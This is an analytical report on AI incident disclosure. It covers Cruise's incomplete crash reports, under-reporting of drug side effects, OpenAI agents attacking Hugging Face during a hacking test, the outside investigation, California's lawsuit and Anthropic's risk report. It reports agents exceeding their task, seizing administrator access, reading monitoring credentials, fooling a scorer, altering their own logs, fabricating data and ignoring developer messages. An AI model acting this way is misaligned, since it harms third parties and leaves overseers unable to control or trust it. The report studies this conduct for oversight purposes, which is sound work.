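Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and a fixation on news coverage. The firm also thought it implausible that Cruise would hide the dragging from the DMV while sending NHTSA the video on the same day.

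Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office describes the charge in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case as long as Cruise kept to a three-year agreement.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. To avoid a trial, a company may accept a charge it could have fought, so the admission does not prove that the law firm was wrong. But anyone who relied on the company's own review in early 2024 would have read a more favorable account than the one Cruise later accepted.

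The California Public Utilities Commission did not need to decide whether Cruise intended to mislead it. Under the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by leaving out essential facts, even without intending to mislead. An official who has to act on a report is equally misinformed whether or not the company meant to mislead.

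Dan Luu, an engineer who summarised the review on his website, argues that Cruise's conduct was normal for the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large tech companies. If he is right, that is a reason to be cautious about AI developers, since most of them grew out of the same industry.

### How an accurate report can mislead

The regulators complained that Cruise's written reports were incomplete. If a crash report ends with the collision, readers will assume that nothing important happened afterwards. An AI developer could mislead readers in the same way if it accurately reported that its agent broke into another company's server and that staff shut the agent down, but left out that the agent had ignored two earlier commands to stop.

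NHTSA could show that Cruise had broken the rules because its form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some employees had thought this covered only the collision, but the wording is fairly clear. SB 53 asks for a "short and plain statement" with no comparable list of details, although its ban on misleading statements might cover some omissions about catastrophic risk.

The omission came to light because there was also a video of the crash, and because officials watched it and told other agencies what it showed. Having the video was not enough, since NHTSA received it before the written report and the report still went uncorrected for a month.

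The crash happened on a public street, where outsiders could record evidence of it. One Cruise engineer pointed out to colleagues that anyone could have deduced the dragging by comparing footage from before the impact with bystanders' videos of where the car ended up. No bystanders are present to record an AI agent misbehaving inside a developer's own systems.

Other omissions attracted less attention. Cruise reviewed its past crash reports and added missing details to four more, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. When NHTSA opened its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents, two that Cruise had reported and two that had appeared only on social media. The two from social media may not have met the threshold for a mandatory report, but NHTSA evidently considered them relevant.

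### Measuring what nobody reported

If a company files no report, there is nothing to check. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because regulators rely on doctors and others to report suspected side effects of drugs.

Researchers usually measure under-reporting by searching thoroughly for side effects in a limited group of patients, for example by monitoring everyone on a hospital ward, and then checking how many of those cases reached the regulator. If they find 100 reactions and the regulator heard about six of them, the under-reporting rate is 94%. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that same rate as the median.

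Rates vary widely, even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a more recent review, gives three examples:

| Reactions studied | Share reported | Actual cases per report |
|---|---|---|
| 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in Canada | 4% | 25 |
| 80 patients with anaphylaxis | 47.5% | 2.1 |
| 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 71.6% | 1.4 |

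The last column is 1 divided by the share reported. An official who used the Canadian figure to interpret the Australian reports would overestimate the number of cases by a factor of about 18.

Researchers can also compare rates without matching individual cases. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who work for a pharmaceutical company, did this for two eye medicines in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022). They compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions found by active monitoring per 10,000 daily doses used.

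Both methods depend on how accurately the closer monitoring identifies drug reactions. The true under-reporting rate is higher than the estimate if the monitoring misses reactions, and may be lower if it counts symptoms that the drug did not cause.

A third method, capture-recapture, estimates the total number of incidents from two incomplete lists. Suppose developers report 20 incidents and victims report 10, with five on both lists. The developers' list then contains half of the incidents that victims reported. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is 40. This works only if the lists are independent, which they probably would not be for AI. A developer is more likely to report an incident that a victim has already noticed, so the lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

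Changes in the number of reports can also mislead. In Ghana, reports of side effects rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Harm from medicines presumably did not rise tenfold in those six years. A sudden rise in AI incident reports could likewise mean that companies had become better at noticing incidents or more willing to report them.

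### Why the 94% figure does not carry over to AI

Most of these studies measure how often health professionals report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that found a strong link between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A busy doctor may not know how to report, or may doubt that the drug was responsible. Frontier developers are few, have lawyers and keep detailed logs, so they might report a larger share of incidents. But they report on their own products, so they have a reason to stay quiet that most doctors do not.

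Evidence from drug companies is closer to the AI case and is not reassuring. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes documented cases of companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. *Side effects are under-reported in peer reviewed journals* (Wise, 2016) describes a review of 28 studies that compared published articles and unpublished documents about the same drug trials. A median of 46% of the published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. As with Cruise, most readers did not have the fuller record.

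The definitions also differ, since a severe skin reaction is a case whether or not anyone reports it, while an AI incident's status under SB 53 can depend on whether it "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Two honest investigators with the same logs might therefore disagree about how many reports were missing.

When a company has reported no incidents, multiplying its reports by a correction factor always gives zero. It is more useful to ask how likely the company would be to report nothing if incidents had happened. Suppose it reports each incident with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that it reports none of n incidents is (1 − r)^n. If r is 6%, as the drug median would suggest, ten incidents would produce no reports about 54% of the time. If r is 71.6%, as in the Australian study, the chance of no reports from ten incidents is about three in a million.

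Nobody outside the companies knows r, the share of incidents that AI developers report to the state. To estimate it, investigators would need to pick a random sample of agent runs, read the complete logs and check how many of the incidents they found had been reported.

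## Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI then let three outside researchers read more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. Hugging Face and OpenAI also published long reports, so readers can compare what the victim, the developer and the outsiders wrote about the same few days.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

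### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the attack. The company announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production systems, reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, shut the agents out and told law enforcement. Its logs contained more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

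The company did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested, wrongly, that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without any. An official who read only this account would probably have looked for a criminal group or a foreign state. But Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware.

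Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which ran to 23 pages when printed (Fortune, 2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the timeline to 27 July and counts roughly 17,600 actions over five days, about 44% of them on 11 July. The timeline included code and other evidence from Hugging Face's systems that outside experts could check. OpenAI had contributed to it, so it was not entirely independent of OpenAI's own account.

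OpenAI's own review later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the attack.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, and called its findings preliminary. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding more details, and that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

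OpenAI released the rest of its account in stages. On 28 July, it added seven bullet points to its post. On 5 August, two employees revealed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that the trouble had started in May (Forlini, 2026). On 26 August, the company published a 37-page technical report and a summary.

The table below relies on OpenAI's technical report for events inside the company. It also shows which of these events OpenAI had already described at Black Hat, based on the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which Willison compiled from a video of the talk.

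| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange unauthorised messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team, which sees instances of both | 5 August (that the team had noticed: 26 August) |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | OpenAI's on-call responders | 26 August |
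| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service; it repairs the service and resumes hacking tests on 7 July | OpenAI's security staff | 5 August |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are | 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows that OpenAI's agents are responsible | 5 August |
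| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags a breach of OpenAI's own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests | OpenAI, which does not yet see a link to Hugging Face | 5 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of them; the companies realise that they are investigating the same attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 21 July (how they realised: 5 August) |

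OpenAI therefore learned of the attack from the victim's blog post, three days after the attack ended, and took four more days to realise that its own agents were responsible. Reuters had reported much the same in July, citing two unnamed people. According to Security Affairs, which quoted the story, Reuters also said the companies had not discussed the breach until about 20 July. OpenAI's inquiry of 17 July became public only later.

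In its first post, right after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report, the team had discovered a breach of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and at that point saw no connection with Hugging Face. Like Cruise's statement that its car had stopped, the sentence in the post was close to true, but many readers would have concluded that OpenAI had itself caught the attack on Hugging Face.

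Two of the bullet points from 28 July were also narrower than they looked. In one, OpenAI wrote that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In August, it added that agents running on a different unreleased model, from the same family as its next model, Astra, had regained administrator access to an internal service on 19 July. OpenAI emphasised that this model had different final training from Astra and was not intended for release. In the other bullet point, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. By then, it knew that agents had taken control of one of its own computing clusters, so it presumably meant activity against other companies.

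### The missed warnings

The most important late disclosures concerned warnings OpenAI had missed. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary of the technical report, that an internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were exchanging messages during an ExploitGym run. Yet OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message system.

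If that is right, some people at the company knew something in June that colleagues in another part of it needed in July. This complicates any law that starts a deadline when a company "discovers" an incident. OpenAI did not explain why the responders let the June run continue, and said it was still reviewing how it handles early signs of misbehaviour.

Describing its own failure, OpenAI wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report from the same day it wrote only that they "could have".

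OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after the attack, so testing them on the same attack probably makes them look more effective than they are. The outside investigators did not check the claim because their remit did not include OpenAI's safeguards.

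### The terms of the outside investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the work in some detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the investigation's general scope and terms. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits, which the team used to analyse the data with AI models.

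The two sides agreed on seven questions. These asked which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded several other subjects:

- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents;
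- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour had developed during training;
- how far the security breach extended;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

The investigators could not question or test the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

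### How access widened

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Too little was certain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 | The set was missing most of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The set was nearly complete for the agreed dates |

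OpenAI had put together the first sets by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much the search had missed, the investigators took a random sample of the messages that agents had sent each other and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Drug researchers use a similar method to measure under-reporting. The investigators could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced 25%. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

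The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but told OpenAI they could also publish with what they had if they described the gaps. OpenAI initially chose the second option because collecting the rest would take a lot of time. After the 30% result, it used a simple search, which the investigators could examine, to gather about 1,200 transcripts. Some of these were already in the earlier set.

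This time the team traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, which gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the messages came from agents outside the set. Many transcripts still had small gaps, so the investigators estimated they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message system.

### AI tools as readers

Three people could not read this much material in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agents had also sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used their own AI agents for most of the reading. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators then checked selected passages by hand.

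One of these tools overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The team did not have time to read all the analysis its tools produced.

Most of the tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The tools often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One tool described an agent's attempt to disguise a malicious change to Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators did not catch any tool lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

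Hugging Face had also used AI to read its logs. It used a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial models it tried first refused to process records of an attack. Future investigators will probably face the same problem, since AI agents can produce more text in a few days than people can read.

### What the investigators added

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 joining the attack. They also found that the research model ran about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%.

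The investigators also gave a different explanation of the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI had written that its models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already produce the hidden codes for their tasks. But many had tasks with no legitimate solution, and their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to reject codes obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The scorer did not make this check, so the attack gained them nothing.

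OpenAI's summary of 26 August largely agrees with this, but its technical report of the same day still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. A government would have reason to care about the difference, because breaking into another company to learn how to fool a checker is closer to the deception that SB 53 covers than cheating on a test by stealing the answers is.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. None tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. The investigators summarised the agents' instructions, which were to solve each task only in the specified way. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left the exact prompt out of its technical report.

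On their third visit, the investigators found that agents had altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Either OpenAI had not observed these cases, or its graders and monitors see different records from the ones it gave the investigators.

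Logs are usually the best evidence of what an agent did, but an agent that can change its own log has some control over that evidence. An investigator would need to compare the log with a second record that the agent could not access. The victim's logs may work, unless the agent has also gained control of the victim's systems.

### The dispute over independence

Critics objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, helped choose the questions, supplied the data and kept the right to redact. It could also decide whether to invite METR back after the next incident. The critics argued that few other industries would accept this as independence, and that OpenAI could take credit for outside scrutiny while controlling how far it went. Some praised the investigators and objected only to the terms of the investigation.

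Their most serious complaint was about events after 13 July. By 19 July, agents had taken administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's research systems. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). As evidence about loss of control, this may be more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because developers depend on monitoring to notice when something has gone wrong.

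OpenAI told the investigators that it had ended the period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That limit is sensible for a study of one attack, but it left the public dependent on OpenAI's own account of the following week. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

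The investigators replied to some of these concerns in their report. OpenAI had invited them back twice and given them more data after they pointed out what was missing. They stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they had noted. They also disclosed a limit of thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The version they gave OpenAI had more than 100, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

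They also admitted to something like the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous later described to California's Senate. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims. Readers cannot tell which passages were affected.

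OpenAI's right to redact evidently did not keep out everything that was awkward for the company. The investigators contradicted its first explanation of the attack and reported altered records that OpenAI's own report did not acknowledge. Their answers to the seven questions therefore deserve a good deal of trust, though their AI tools may have made errors. The statement about redactions offers no similar assurance about the week after 13 July, because the investigators drew no conclusions about that week.

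Some critics would prefer permanent investigators with a legal right to enter a company, like those who examine air crashes. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might also reveal more about the missing week, since a court can order a company to hand over its records.

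## OpenAI's published incidents and the larger count given to California

OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on occasions besides the attack on Hugging Face, and in September 2026 the company set up a process for publishing such cases. By 16 October it had published 19, most from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). A month later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

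The two figures probably count different things, so the difference of about 60 is not enough to show that OpenAI hid incidents, though it may have done so.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI released its first six reports on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company uses "misalignment" for cases such as models acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight, according to *OpenAI flags new incidents of 'concerning' behavior* (Chan, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

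OpenAI therefore wrote the definition, applies it and drafts the reports. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

The six cases varied widely. In one, a model searched GitHub for leaked API keys (passwords that let a program use an online service), and later made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. In another, models in separate training exercises used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange answers. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol set out to hide mistakes and invent missing data. That is misalignment by OpenAI's definition, but few people would call it a loss of control, since the model did not escape from anything.

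OpenAI also groups several events into one case. In one case, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions to itself, including some to ignore its developer's messages, in 27 summaries of its own work. Another case covers two occasions, in October and January, when models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. Counting each occurrence separately gives at least 33 events in the same six reports.

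### What California counted

The larger figure comes from the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed on 16 November. In the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to having lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The introduction does not quote OpenAI or list the incidents, so "lost control" could be the company's own phrase or the state's summary of something milder. SB 53 does not settle the meaning, because it uses "loss of control" without defining it.

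The category may have come from a question the state asked. Officials who issue a subpoena, a legal demand for information, usually define its terms and have reason to define them broadly. In August, for example, the Alabama Attorney General's Office sent OpenAI a subpoena about the "July 2026 Intrusion". It defined this to include any incident that month in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to any device, network, credential, account, database or electronic service. That definition would cover an agent that used one leaked password as well as the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. If California asked a similarly broad question, OpenAI may have counted many events it did not think worth publishing.

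The figure also changed as people repeated it. Bonta's press release gave it as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a news article labelled as AI-assisted. At a press conference, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Katz (2026) wrote in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that agents had "escaped containment" more than 80 times. This is a stronger claim, because an agent can defy its instructions without leaving the test environment.

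The state compared the 80 incidents with the 27 that OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The 27 may exceed Fortune's count of 19 because OpenAI kept publishing cases after mid-October, or because the state counted incidents that Fortune did not.

If all 27 are among the 80 or so, OpenAI had published about a third of the losses of control it knew about. The share could be lower, because some published cases, such as the invented data, may not be losses of control. It could also be higher if OpenAI counted every occurrence for the state but grouped several into each public report. OpenAI may also have left some incidents unpublished until an investigation finished.

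California's comparison has a weaker baseline than the studies of drug side effects because OpenAI can count only the incidents it noticed. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions to restrain them. An incident that the monitoring system misses may never be counted.

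The total also doesn't show how severe the incidents were. Eighty agents that each opened a forbidden web page would be less worrying than one attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### Delays in discovery and notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The incident sounds more serious in the California complaint, which mentions attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". The two descriptions can both be accurate, since an agent can get into a database without reading or copying much of its contents.

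A June breach and a September notice could mean that OpenAI took months to discover the breach, or that it knew and was slow to tell anyone. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would help with slow notice, but late discovery calls for better monitoring.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to public websites | October 2025 and January 2026 | Probably mid-March 2026 or later | 16 September 2026 |
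| Medicare breach | June 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 (OpenAI's role: 21 July) |
| Two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" | Months before OpenAI discovered them | By mid-October 2026 | Mid-October 2026 |

In the first row, the date when OpenAI noticed the uploads is an inference. OpenAI wrote in September that it had observed all six cases in the previous six months, but the first upload took place the October before. If OpenAI's wording is accurate, it noticed that upload more than four months after it happened.

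OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Neither deadline would have helped while OpenAI was unaware of the two "critical" incidents. OpenAI allows more time for complex cases, which generally involve third parties, but may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

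The slower track therefore applies to the cases that someone outside the company most needs to know about. Giving a victim time to repair the flaw that an agent used is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim. A victim who hears about a breach months later may also have deleted the logs it would need to check OpenAI's account.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early October that the company would disclose more incidents but that none was as severe as those already public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The four cases that followed in mid-October involved financial, medical and government data, and included the two rated "critical". Altman's statement may still be true, since the public already knew about the Hugging Face incident, but it probably led some people to expect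 less serious cases.

### The lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served it with a subpoena on 30 September. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court less than seven weeks later.

One of Bonta's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Headwaters Wire reports that these policies included the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, which called for continuous monitoring.

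The other claim is public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community or many people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, return improperly obtained money, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted each customer OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter more than either sum.

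The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things a party believes but does not claim to know first-hand. Bonta's staff should know first-hand whether OpenAI gave them the count of 80, but they depend on OpenAI for its accuracy.

### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described selected security incidents in general terms. If he is right, the state had the total number of incidents but not the dates, targets and damage it needed to interpret that number.

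OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for withholding part of what the state wanted. Companies often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena, and some of the details could help other attackers. Outsiders would need to see the subpoenas and the replies to judge whether OpenAI withheld more than those reasons justified.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He added that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In the statement, which Barmann (2026) quotes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, he does not dispute the count, and he uses "misalignment" for what the state calls loss of control.

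Pusateri has a point about other companies. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a separate California lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Citing press reports, they allege that the companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds and then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. But a problem that other companies share can still endanger the public, and Pusateri did not answer the allegation that OpenAI had misled people about its safeguards.

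Bonta repeated his main accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December. That answer may show whether the company disputes the number or the phrase "lost control".

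### "Self-serving" statements and admissions

Bonta calls both OpenAI's public statements about the Hugging Face attack and the blog posts it sent in response to his subpoenas "self-serving". But when OpenAI gives his office a damaging number, he presents it as an admission and bases further arguments on it.

Lawyers use whatever helps their case, but there is also a sound reason to treat OpenAI's reassurances and its incident reports differently. OpenAI benefits if people believe its reassurances, so it might offer them even if they were false. It has much less reason to invent losses of control. Someone who suspects that OpenAI plays down its problems should therefore expect the real number of incidents to be at least 80.

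But OpenAI also had reasons to report a high count. Understating it to an attorney general could create new legal trouble, so careful lawyers might include every doubtful case. A high count also fits OpenAI's argument that the whole industry has this problem and needs common rules. The count is therefore better evidence that OpenAI had recorded at least 80 events of some kind than that it had suffered 80 serious losses of control.

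Bonta is less consistent when he dismisses whole documents. For example, he alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems, which the public knows largely because OpenAI published it. A damaging claim in a company's blog post is no less credible because the same post also makes a reassuring one.

Some statements both help and hurt the company that makes them. OpenAI says it did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until days afterwards. This helps the company against an accusation that it knowingly let the attack continue, but also suggests that its monitoring was poor. Bonta writes that OpenAI "claims" to have learned late, as if he doubted it, and then cites the delay as proof of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring. The delay proves this only if OpenAI is telling the truth. Elsewhere, he alleges that the company "ignored or missed" earlier warning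 signs, which lets him argue either that it knew or that it should have known.

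## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it

Unlike the count of incidents OpenAI gave California, a risk report also has to cover things that have not happened yet. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models as they stood on 15 July, and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In February it had rated the same risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

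Anthropic issues a report like this every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy it wrote for itself. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the latest version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). An official therefore cannot assume that Anthropic would halt a model if its own argument for safety failed.

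### What Anthropic claimed

The claim mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines whether such a model, working inside an organisation with access to important systems, might tamper with those systems or with people's decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model could falsify the results of safety research or plant hidden flaws in code or training data to help future models. It could also copy itself to outside computers, keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own, or interfere with other AI developers or governments. Anthropic assesses biological and chemical weapons separately.

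Anthropic states most of its judgments in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Words may be more honest than falsely precise numbers, but an official who has to weigh a danger against the harm a shutdown would do still has to estimate the probabilities. If the threshold for acting is 1%, the decision depends on whether "low" means 0.1% or 5%.

### How the argument fits together

Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds. The expected harm from each kind is roughly the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, times the chance that safeguards fail.

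| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nobody stops it | Would safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | No estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low expected harm, taking existence and severity together | (included at left) | Likely |

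The second row depends almost entirely on its first entry. Anthropic is only modestly confident that it could contain a broadly and severely misaligned model, so it needs to show that it has not built one.

### What the models could do

Anthropic's first premise is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to defeat oversight on purpose. A model with such capabilities could plan and carry out a harmful act without Anthropic noticing.

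Most of the other premises depend on this one, because Anthropic often reasons that it would have seen evidence of severe misalignment if there were any. How much a clean result is worth depends on how often the checks would catch a real problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model is severely misaligned. If the tests would expose such a model 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they would expose it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%, almost ten times as high. (Both figures assume that the tests never raise a false alarm.)

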